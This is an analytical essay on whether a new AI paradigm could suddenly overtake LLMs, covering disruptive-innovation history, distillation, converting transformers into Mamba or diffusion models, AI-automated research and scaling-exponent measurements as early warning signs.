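The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that the products that bring down leading companies often start out inferior. His main example was the disk drive. In 1981 a new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch drives used in minicomputers held 60 and cost less per megabyte. But the new drive was smaller, lighter and cheaper to buy, so makers of desktop computers wanted it. Their orders paid for improvements until the small drives were good enough for minicomputers too.

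A challenger to LLMs could survive in the same way, by selling to customers who need something LLMs do badly. *Foom & Doom 1* allows that an early brain-like AI might make money in robotics, for example, while most people still ignored it. Such sales would fund years of improvement before the challenger competed with LLMs directly.

Christensen thought that only some new technologies start out worse. He called products like the small disk drive "disruptive" and innovations that improve what existing customers already value "sustaining". Many sustaining innovations were better from the start, and established companies usually adopted them successfully. His theory explains how a technology can start out worse and still win, but not what share of winning technologies started that way.

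In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tracked 14 technologies in four markets. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then rise sharply. The performance curves of two rivals could cross several times or never, whereas the common belief they were testing was that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. If the curves never cross, either the new technology was better from the beginning or it never caught up.

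In lighting, the lead changed hands twice. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps went many years without improving and fell behind arc lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. An LLM that had stopped improving might recover in the same way. Sudden bursts of progress also make it risky to predict when one technology will overtake another by assuming that both improve steadily. Whether a challenger starts ahead or behind may depend on which technology has had the latest burst.

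The company that introduces a technology may not be the one that makes it successful. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung became the market leader. So the same new AI idea might start behind LLMs if a small group builds it and ahead of them if a large company does.

A better new technology doesn't always replace the old one. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, argue that the two can coexist for a long time, partly because some customers use both. People might use a new kind of AI for research and keep LLMs for writing, and then there would be no single date when one replaced the other.

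### Can a threatened technology improve faster?

Sailing ships kept improving in the nineteenth century while steamships were taking over their trade. Some historians and economists concluded that competition from a new technology makes companies work harder on the old one, and they call this the sailing ship effect. The effect could delay a challenger. In the earlier example of two crossing curves, the challenger caught up after two years. If the threat had made the incumbent gain 20 points a year from the start instead of 10, catching up would have taken three years.

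It is doubtful whether the sailing-ship effect is real, since an old technology that improves while a new one spreads might have improved anyway. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly classic cases and found the effect in neither. An earlier version, Howells (2000), concluded that the effect is likely to be rare, if it happens at all. *The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* treats it as a useful idea, but notes that scholars had mostly taken it for granted without properly defining or investigating it.

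LLM developers probably have less room to speed up than most threatened companies, because they already compete fiercely with one another. And if a challenger improved unnoticed and was already far ahead at its debut, they would have had no reason to respond before then.

### Simple ideas that people found late

Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. He offers four exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The torpedo bat, which became famous in 2025, is thickest where the batter usually hits the ball.

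Bitcoin combined useful parts that nobody had put together before. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta patented a form of blockchain in 1991, and in 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor published the idea of proof-of-work, which discourages abuse by making computers do laborious calculations. Bitcoin's inventor, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, combined these with other known techniques in 2008. The main new idea was to trust whichever version of the records had the longest chain. Somebody could perhaps have done this in the 1990s.

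People usually reply, in line with Christiano's argument about investment, that few of these inventions had large budgets. Luggage companies were not spending billions on research, and no industry was competing to build Bitcoin.

Wheeled suitcases, the new bat and Bitcoin are good evidence that simple ideas can go unnoticed, but not that such ideas produce enormous leads. Wheels made suitcases easier to move, and the new bat may help some players a little, but neither was far ahead of its predecessor on a measure that many people were trying to improve. Bitcoin was much slower than card payments and attracted people who wanted money without banks, so it looks more like one of Christensen's disruptive products, which start behind on the main measure.

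Nuclear weapons did arrive with an enormous lead, but they could hardly have come much earlier, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. Byrnes replies that this makes the comparison more apt, because missing knowledge about learning could be holding back the next kind of AI, just as missing knowledge of physics held back nuclear weapons.

### Which of these technologies does AI resemble?

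Governments and companies now spend more on AI than they spent on almost any technology in AI Impacts' study, which is a reason to expect smooth progress. One AI researcher who discussed the study's sample of 50 technologies agreed. He added that people often knew in advance what might cause a jump, as with nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. He could see nothing comparable in AI.

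AI Impacts still lists how effort affects jumps in performance as an open question. Performance improved smoothly in particle accelerators and computer chess. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This spending helped cause the jump to nuclear weapons because it came soon after the discovery that made it worthwhile.

Armies had been paying for better explosives for centuries before the nuclear bomb, but no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have produced one, because its energy came from a different physical process. Similarly, spending on LLMs would not help produce a brain-like algorithm if the brain learns by a principle that LLM research does not study. The comparison is imperfect because physicists could calculate that splitting atoms would release vastly more energy than burning chemicals, whereas nobody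 can yet calculate how much less computing a brain-like algorithm would need.

LLMs therefore seem to belong with the heavily funded technologies, and a challenger might belong with the discoveries. But Byrnes expects a challenger that is both cheap to develop and far ahead of a well-funded rival, and none of his four examples is both. The ceramic superconductors come closer. Two researchers at IBM found the first one, and within a year or so a related material was 140 years ahead of the trend. Yet most hospital scanners still use the older metal superconductors, which must be kept much colder but are easier to make into wire. A new kind of AI could likewise learn far more efficiently than LLMs and still take decades to replace them.

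## What could a new paradigm inherit from the old one?

A new AI paradigm could inherit a lot from LLMs, because it might be able to use the chips, software, data and products that companies have built for them. How much it could inherit depends on how closely it resembles an LLM.

| Asset | What a challenger must share with LLMs to use it |
|---|---|
| Data centre buildings and power | Only a need for electronic computers |
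| AI chips | Work that splits into huge numbers of simple, parallel calculations |
| Training and serving software | Many of the same building blocks |
| Cleaned text | The ability to learn from text |
| Test environments | The ability to act by reading and typing |
| Trained weights (the numbers a network has learned) | Most of the network's design |
| Model outputs | The ability to learn from text, or the same list of tokens |
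| Products and users | The same kinds of input and output |

Almost any AI could use the data center buildings, but only one very similar to today's models could use the trained weights, which hold nearly everything an LLM has learned.

### The hardware lottery

The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks benefited in this way when graphics cards designed for computer games turned out to suit them. Chip makers have since designed chips with LLMs in mind. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes presumes that changes to graphics chips since 2019 have made them fit transformers better. A method that needs different hardware may therefore look worse than it is.

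DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model from Google DeepMind, illustrates how much the hardware can matter. It drafts 256 tokens at once, then corrects them over several passes. When an ordinary LLM answers a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. DiffusionGemma uses that spare capacity. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports a speed of about 1,500 tokens a second on one H100, compared with about 300 for the LLM it was made from.

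The new model can be five times as fast as an ordinary LLM in some settings, but it can lose this advantage in a busy data centre, where the chips are already in heavy use serving many people at once. With more than about 32 simultaneous users, the ordinary LLM produces more text in total. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, add that the new model can cost more to run in busy cloud services and may be no faster on Apple's computers.

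A brain-like AI might suit today's chips even less. Byrnes expects it to run on one gaming GPU. But a reader who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain is good at moving signals between neurons, and that chips are much worse at this than at arithmetic. The reader passed on a chatbot's estimate that matching the brain's signal traffic would take 5,000 modern GPUs. Nobody had checked that number, so it deserves little weight, but it shows how much an estimate can change when people count something other than FLOP.

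Researchers can also change a method to suit the chips. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), for example, redesigns one of the newer alternatives to standard attention to suit Google's TPUs. If no such redesign worked, a developer could put new chips in the same buildings, but designing and manufacturing them usually takes years.

Software causes similar problems on a smaller scale. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, uses a new type of layer that did not work well with the usual way of reusing saved work on text the model has already read. Its developer, Kimi (2026), contributed new code for this to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The delay was minor because most of K3 still uses familiar parts. An algorithm copied from the brain might need new software for almost everything.

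### Data, tests and customers

Any new method that learns from text could use the text that LLM developers have already cleaned from the start. Byrnes thinks nanochat was cheaper to train than GPT-2 partly because it learned from carefully selected educational pages, whereas GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Byrnes's brain-like AI would gain much less from cleaned text, since he doesn't expect its abilities to come from a stock of training data.

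A new paradigm might get more out of the test environments, which are programs where AI agents practise tasks such as repairing software and have their results checked automatically. A system that learns by acting needs an environment to act in, and developers have already built many for LLMs, though the system would have to learn to read and type before it could use them.

Products are fairly easy to pass on, even between rivals. Kimi ran some of its tests of K3 inside Claude Code, a programming tool made by its competitor Anthropic. But Kimi warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a user switches to it partway through a session with another model. A brain-like AI would probably be harder to fit into existing products. Byrnes expects it to keep learning while it works, whereas today's services give everyone copies of the same fixed model.

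Existing companies own the products and the customer relationships. A small group with a better method could inherit them only by selling or licensing its work to one of those companies.

### How distillation works

A challenger can inherit skills by learning from an LLM's outputs. In distillation, the older model is the teacher and the new one is the student:

1. The developer gives both models the same piece of text.
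2. Each model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. It adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats the process with more text.

The usual measure of the difference is

difference = sum over possible tokens of p(teacher) × log[p(teacher) ÷ p(student)]

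Suppose the teacher gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, while the student gives each 50%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the student from the teacher is about 0.37. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its finished text because they also show how plausible every other word would have been. The student can learn from them directly only if it uses the same list of tokens as the teacher and its developer can access the probabilities. Otherwise, the developer can train the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text. Almost any system that learns from text could be trained this way.

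A student model trained only on text it didn't write may do badly when it has to generate its own. One small mistake puts it in a situation that wasn't in its training data, and further mistakes follow. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the student write its own answers while the teacher model scored every token. After 400 million tokens of this training, the student solved 33% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. An identical student trained on the teacher's finished answers solved 17.5%.

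Owners of closed models can restrict distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms limit using their models' answers to build competitors. In September 2026, The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Stricter enforcement would hurt small challengers most, since a company that distils its own models needs nobody's permission. But a challenger could also distil models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3. If open models are only about four months behind closed ones, as Epoch AI found, losing access to closed models would not set a challenger back far.

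### Rebuilding a trained transformer

An architecture similar to the transformer can inherit some of a trained transformer's weights. The developer replaces some parts of the trained model, keeps the rest, and uses distillation to recover the lost performance.

Most such work replaces attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another. For each new word, the model computes a query q, which it compares with a key k for every earlier word. It then blends the earlier words' values v, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Leaving out a scaling constant,

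output = Σ exp(q·kᵢ) vᵢ ÷ Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

The model has to keep every earlier key and value, so each new word costs more than the last. Linear attention replaces exp(q·k) with a product of two separate terms, φ(q)·φ(k). The model can then add up everything about the earlier words in advance and store it in a table S of fixed size:

new S = old S + v φ(k)ᵀ
output = S φ(q)

Each word now takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but S is a compressed summary, so details can get lost. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also keep a running summary of fixed size and can learn how quickly to discard old information from it.

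Because these designs are mathematically related, the old model's weights have corresponding places in the new one. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained linear attention to imitate the attention in a transformer with a billion parameters. They then put its queries, keys and values into the matching parts of a Mamba layer, which they initially set to forget nothing. After 10 billion tokens of training, the new model nearly matched the original at predicting text, with a perplexity of 14.01 compared with 13.86 (lower is better). It did somewhat worse on tasks that required recalling details from earlier in the text, as one would expect from a model that compresses what it has read into a summary.

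Raje and colleagues avoided most of that loss by keeping some of the old layers. They took Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model with 36 attention layers, and replaced 27 of them with a form of linear attention. Training took three steps:

1. Each new layer learned to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced (100 million tokens).
2. The whole model learned to match the original's predictions on existing text (900 million tokens).
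3. The model wrote its own answers and the original judged them (2 billion tokens).

The rebuilt model found facts hidden in long texts as reliably as the original and kept 83% of its average mathematics score. A second model, rebuilt the same way, kept 93%. Both needed about a quarter of the original's memory for long texts. Earlier conversions often did fine on short tests but failed on long ones. Of those the team tested, the best kept 68% of its original model's ability to find hidden facts, and some kept almost none.

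Nearly all this work is on small models. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) surveys conversion methods and finds only one that researchers had applied to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It took 454 hours of H100 time, which would cost less than $3,000 at the $6 an hour used earlier. But the method's only test on long texts used a much smaller model, which failed unless it had trained on that task. The most expensive method in the survey took 18,328 hours of H100 time, or about $110,000, for a model of at most 4 billion parameters.

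### Turning LLMs into diffusion models

Diffusion changes how a model writes, so it is a bigger departure from an ordinary LLM than a new attention layer, but a diffusion model can still reuse the old weights. *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) converted four existing LLMs by letting each word take account of later words as well as earlier ones. The original weights stayed unchanged, and only small additions were trained to fill in hidden words. Each conversion took three to four hours on one rented GPU and cost about $11. The paper estimates that training LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, from scratch cost about $675,000.

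The best conversion averaged 50.6% on nine tests, nearly matching LLaDA's 51.9% but well below the original LLM's 65.7%. The $11 cost does not include training the original LLM, which somebody else had already paid for. The converted model answered general-knowledge questions about as well as before, perhaps helped by practice questions in its training data. But its score fell from 87% to 64% on school mathematics problems and from 74% to 26% on a programming test. This kind of cheap conversion seems to preserve factual knowledge better than the ability to work through a problem.

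Google DeepMind spent far more on DiffusionGemma, though still less than 10% of the number of tokens it had used to train the original Gemma 4. The results were much better:

| Original model | New design | Extra training | Score after conversion, against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Mamba | 10 billion tokens | Perplexity 14.01 against 13.86 (lower is better) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27 of 36 attention layers replaced | 3 billion tokens | 67.6% against 81.1% in mathematics |
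| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Diffusion | 0.1 billion tokens | 50.6% against 65.7% on nine tests |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | Diffusion | Under 10% of the original's tokens | 69.1% against 88.3% in competition mathematics; 73.2% against 82.3% in PhD-level science |

Every converted model in the table is somewhat worse than its original, so a new paradigm that inherits weights tends to start slightly behind. Training LLaDA took 130,000 GPU hours, and Kuiper and Bagheri nearly matched its level in an afternoon.

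The challenger's starting point also rises as LLMs improve. *Dream 7B* (2025), which describes another diffusion model built from an LLM, notes that each better LLM can quickly be turned into a better diffusion model without training from scratch. A challenger built this way does not need years to catch up with the work LLM developers have already done.

### Models that mix old and new

Some developers now combine linear and full attention from the start. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a newer form of linear attention in most of its layers and full attention in the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have a similar design. In the version with 27 billion parameters, 16 of the 64 layers use full attention.

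The old layers are there because they help. According to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), the developers of an earlier Kimi model compared different proportions of old and new layers at the same training compute. Three new layers for each old one worked best, and equal numbers came close. Comparing only the two pure designs would have missed the best option.

The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, which includes gains from better training methods and data as well as the new layers. At the 41-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, a 2.5-fold gain takes about three months. K3 was still behind the best closed models of the time. Linear attention, which researchers once proposed as a replacement for the transformer's main component, has entered leading models without any visible jump.

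This is good evidence about methods closely related to LLMs, but weaker evidence about a new paradigm, since these models still learn mainly by predicting text. Even diffusion may be less different than it looks. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) says that diffusion models differ from ordinary LLMs partly in how they generate text. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, and it scores higher when it does.

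### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Distillation rewards a student model for matching its teacher, so it can bring a challenger up to the level of LLMs but does not reward it for going further. Raje and colleagues chose the original model as the teacher because they wanted to recover lost abilities, not add new ones. A student can still beat its teacher, as one of theirs did on a set of school mathematics problems (84.8% against 80.2%), but distillation alone is unlikely to produce a large lead.

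To get well ahead, a system built on the new paradigm has to learn something it can't get from the old one. It could do this by trial and error, as AlphaGo Master did after starting from human games. Inherited skills can make trial and error more productive, because the system needs some successes to learn from.

Inheritance can also hold a challenger back. DiffusionGemma's developers say it is worse than the original Gemma 4 partly because they trained it for a short time and emphasized speed. They also say it inherited design choices, training settings and a data mixture that suited an ordinary LLM but may not suit diffusion. A challenger built this way may never show how well its method could work with a design of its own. If somebody later trained a challenger from scratch at full scale, performance could improve suddenly.

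### Would a brain-like AI learn from LLMs?

In his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues for a gradual change partly because basically every paradigm lets developers combine imitation with trial and error, and perhaps with LLMs too. He therefore expects a new paradigm's benefits to arrive bit by bit. Kimi K3 and Google's work on diffusion fit this argument, at least for methods that resemble LLMs.

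Byrnes doubts that this would work with a brain-like AI. He accepts that predicting what other people would say helps a learner, but not that repeating it does. His example of learning without imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, whose grammar children created although nobody had shown them a grammatical language. An LLM trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar. The sign language is good evidence that brains can learn without imitation, but it doesn't show that imitation is useless to them, since children who hear a language learn it instead of inventing their own.

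Greenblatt replies that it doesn't matter whether people call it prediction or imitation, as long as human data helps the AI progress more smoothly through the range of human ability. He thinks people learn less from imitation than LLMs do mostly because people see far less data. Developers can also change the brain's algorithm, and they only need to find some way to use the data.

Byrnes is equally sceptical about moving parts of the brain's design into LLMs. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the part that matters, and that LLM researchers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. An early mixture that was no better than an LLM would not contradict his forecast of fast progress, which starts only when the new AI outdoes LLMs at something. The disagreement is therefore about whether a partly finished brain-like method, mixed with an LLM, would do valuable things that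 neither could do alone. If it would, companies would have a reason to adopt it early, and its effects would build up gradually.

A brain-like AI might also learn by asking LLMs questions. If it learned as fast as Byrnes expects, no human teacher could keep up. DiffusionGemma writes 1,500 tokens a second, several hundred times as fast as people speak. An LLM could therefore remove one of the obstacles to training such an AI in two weeks, which would make its arrival more sudden.

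### Less time behind

The earlier example of two crossing curves shows how inheritance could change what people see. The incumbent scores 100 and gains 10 points a year. With only its own abilities, the challenger would score 40 and gain 40 points a year. Suppose distillation immediately brings the challenger to 90% of the incumbent's score.

If the inherited skills add to the challenger's own, it starts at 90 and still gains 40 points a year. Otherwise, it gets 90% of the incumbent's score until its own abilities alone would earn more.

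| Year | Incumbent | Challenger without inheritance | Challenger if the skills add up | Challenger if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 110 | 80 | 130 | 99 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 170 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 160 | 210 | 160 |

If the skills add up, the challenger takes the lead after four months instead of two years. Yearly tests would show it going from 10 points behind to 20 points ahead, a lead equal to two years of progress at the old rate. If the skills don't add up, it takes the lead after two years, as it would have without any help. For most of that time, it looks like a slightly worse LLM, and its scores don't reveal that its own abilities are growing four times as fast as the incumbent's.

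Companies that already have LLMs can use the same inheritance to bring in a new method gradually. They can replace a few layers at a time, or send easy questions to the new model and hard ones to the old one. Google DeepMind suggests something like this for DiffusionGemma, which could switch between its two ways of writing depending on the difficulty of the task and how quickly the user needs an answer. Customers would notice a series of modest improvements.

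That works only if the old and new parts fit together. A challenger too different to share an LLM's layers or weights could still use the same data centres and test environments, and ask the LLM questions. It would have much of the help it needs for a fast start, but companies could not easily adopt it piece by piece.

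## How does AI that does AI research change the answer?

Companies now use LLMs to do part of their AI research, including planning experiments, writing code and interpreting the results. This could help a new paradigm mature sooner, but it also improves LLMs, so the new paradigm would have to reach a higher level to overtake them.

### The rising bar

Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need, and look for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best public models, that is now up to 27 hours. If a challenger takes m months to mature, then in the meantime

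increase in LLMs' task length = 2^(m ÷ 3.6)

In two years, the length of tasks that LLMs can complete would double about 6.7 times, a hundredfold increase. A challenger that began development today and matured in two years would compete with LLMs that could complete tasks of 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work. The increase would be tenfold if the challenger matured in one year and a thousandfold if it took three.

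These figures assume that the trend continues, and they don't mean that LLMs would be 100 times as capable. The agent in the earlier example, which has to get every step right, can complete tasks 100 times as long if its error rate falls from 1% per step to 0.01%. A challenger's task length would also rise sharply if its errors became rarer.

The trend also describes mostly software tasks that a computer can check. Models do worse where success is harder to define. For example, Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A challenger with good judgment might therefore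 find existing models much easier to match in ordinary research than on METR's tests.

### Who gets the help?

Some of the recent progress is probably due to AI research done by AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the company's internal data and found that AI had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could instead be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

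How AI that does AI research affects a challenger depends on which paradigm it helps. In the earlier example of two crossing curves, LLMs score 100 and the challenger scores 40.

| Effect of AI research | LLMs' yearly gain | Challenger's yearly gain | Time to catch up | Score when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 2 years | 120 |
| Doubles LLMs' progress only | 20 | 40 | 3 years | 160 |
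| Quadruples LLMs' progress only | 40 | 40 | Never | None |
| Doubles both | 20 | 80 | 1 year | 120 |
| Doubles LLMs' progress and quadruples the challenger's | 20 | 160 | 5 months | 109 |

LLMs will probably get most of the help from AI systems that do research at first, because LLM developers own those systems and the chips. But a young paradigm has more easy improvements left, and much of the engineering it lacks is work that models already do well. For example, models have sped up nanochat.

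### How well do models plan experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models plan AI experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model being tested proposes an experiment. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The first model then plans the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

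The eight tasks include choosing training data and training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score ÷ model's chip time to reach it

If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

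The final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. If recent rates continued for two years, the multiplier would grow 256-fold, but the final scores would only triple. Models are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with less computing, but they are improving more slowly at surpassing it.

Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 means getting the same result in less than half the time. That could be valuable for a young paradigm if its experiments have to happen in sequence. If a challenger needed two years of such work, a multiplier of 2.3 would shorten that to about ten months, and LLMs' task length would grow about sevenfold in that time, instead of 100-fold over the two years.

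But research on a new paradigm would be harder than these tasks, which have clear goals and can usually be scored in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts who made the best attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

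Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows how automated research could make a new paradigm irrelevant by producing superintelligence first. In 2025, Byrnes forecast that the new paradigm would arrive in 5 to 25 years, which means 2030 at the earliest.

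### Could AI find the new method?

Models that improve existing methods may still be bad at inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had an LLM classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known parts and some substantially changed a known part. None contained a major part that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found no such part either.

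The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent a new kind of AI, so the test can't show whether models would do worse than people over several years.

Other tests look at how well models choose what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' work in broad direction but were far behind on concrete approaches. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated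 77% for another human researcher.

Both tests score models on how closely they agree with human researchers, which is a poor measure of the ability to find a neglected paradigm. A model that proposed neural networks for image recognition in 2010 would have scored badly. The results still suggest that models are not yet reliable judges of research ideas, and a company that let them choose its projects might miss a good new paradigm for the same reasons people do.

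The amount of computing in each experiment could also limit what AI researchers find. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that better algorithms raised efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the compute budgets developers actually used. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Millions of AI researchers who could run only small experiments might therefore progress slowly, even if their ideas were good.

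Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, rules out the strongest claims that experiments are the bottleneck in automated research, because extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. If it does, a brain-like AI that could train on ten H100s would gain more from automated research than LLMs. A challenger that beat LLMs only in huge training runs would gain much less.

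### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects LLMs to help people find the next paradigm, but only as research tools like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He isn't sure he would care if LLMs found the new paradigm almost by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

A learning algorithm would need the same amount of computing whoever discovered it, but the discoverer could greatly affect where the paradigm starts. If a small group found it, months might pass before anyone tried it with serious resources, whereas if AIs doing research at a large company found it, thousands of copies of them could start improving it the same day.

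Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose answer might be simple but hard to find. He thought it might have remained unproved even if companies had spent billions of dollars on it over the previous decade. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check of the whole proof with two separate programs, which found no errors.

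Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March he had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas of it.

The proof weakens the claim that LLMs cannot find deep ideas. In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron that LLMs struggle more the further they get from anything people have done before. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, but Claude supplied many of the ideas that followed, building on existing mathematics as human mathematicians do.

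The proof gives less support to Byrnes's view that the missing idea may be simple. It is seventeen million lines long and not elegant, although a shortened version appeared within five days and mathematicians may simplify it much further. The hypothesis may simply have been hard to prove. If the brain's learning algorithm is similarly hard to discover, AI might still find it, but the result could be a complicated system that takes a lot of work to make efficient.

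It is not yet known whether LLMs can find a new learning algorithm. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. That limit would matter little here, since a learning algorithm consists of mathematics and code.

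Testing the algorithm would be a bigger obstacle. Mathematicians have had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and Lean can check with near certainty whether a step in a proof is valid. Nobody can state so precisely what a better learning algorithm must do. A good algorithm may also look worse than LLMs in early or small tests.

### A smoother change or a sharper one?

Automated research would make the change smoother if companies used it to explore many methods and tested them often. A company might not pay people to work for years on a method that scores 40 when LLMs score 100, but it could afford to have AI models keep improving and testing it. If models continue to work mainly by combining and adapting known methods, they will probably first find methods similar to LLMs, which companies can adopt a piece at a time.

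Faster progress also leaves less time to notice a challenger catching up. In the example where AI research doubles the progress of both paradigms, the challenger gains 60 points a year on LLMs instead of 30. With a test every three months and no sudden advances, it could be up to 15 points ahead the first time it beats them, instead of 7.5. Companies would have to test twice as often to keep the lead as small as before.

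The change would be even sharper if automated researchers relied on small experiments to decide which methods to pursue. They could reject thousands of ideas, including one that would beat LLMs at a larger scale. When someone later tested that idea with enough compute, the automated researchers could quickly supply the engineering it lacked.

Once a challenger became better than LLMs at AI research, its developers could also use it to improve itself. If it was better at only some parts of the work, such as choosing experiments, they could use it for those parts and LLMs for the rest, and progress would speed up in stages. If it became better at every part at about the same time, its lead could start growing much faster within a few months.

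## What early signs would show that a challenger is about to leapfrog?

If a challenger's lead can grow within months, people need signs that appear before its debut. Measuring how a method improves with more compute, data or experience is more useful than looking for a high score on a popular test. A high score is a weak sign because a new method can get one without being more general than the old one.

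### What researchers could measure

The most informative measurement is probably the scaling exponent, which describes how quickly a method's error falls as compute grows. Researchers would train the challenger and an LLM at several sizes, tune each model separately, and compare the exponents. They would need a wide range of sizes, because real differences between exponents are small. The transformer's exponent is 0.026 higher than the LSTM's, so each tenfold increase in compute changes the ratio between their errors by only about 6%.

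Suppose each measurement of the error is off by about 2%, and researchers train each method at two sizes. The uncertainty in the difference between the exponents is then

standard error ≈ 0.017 ÷ (number of tenfold steps between the sizes)

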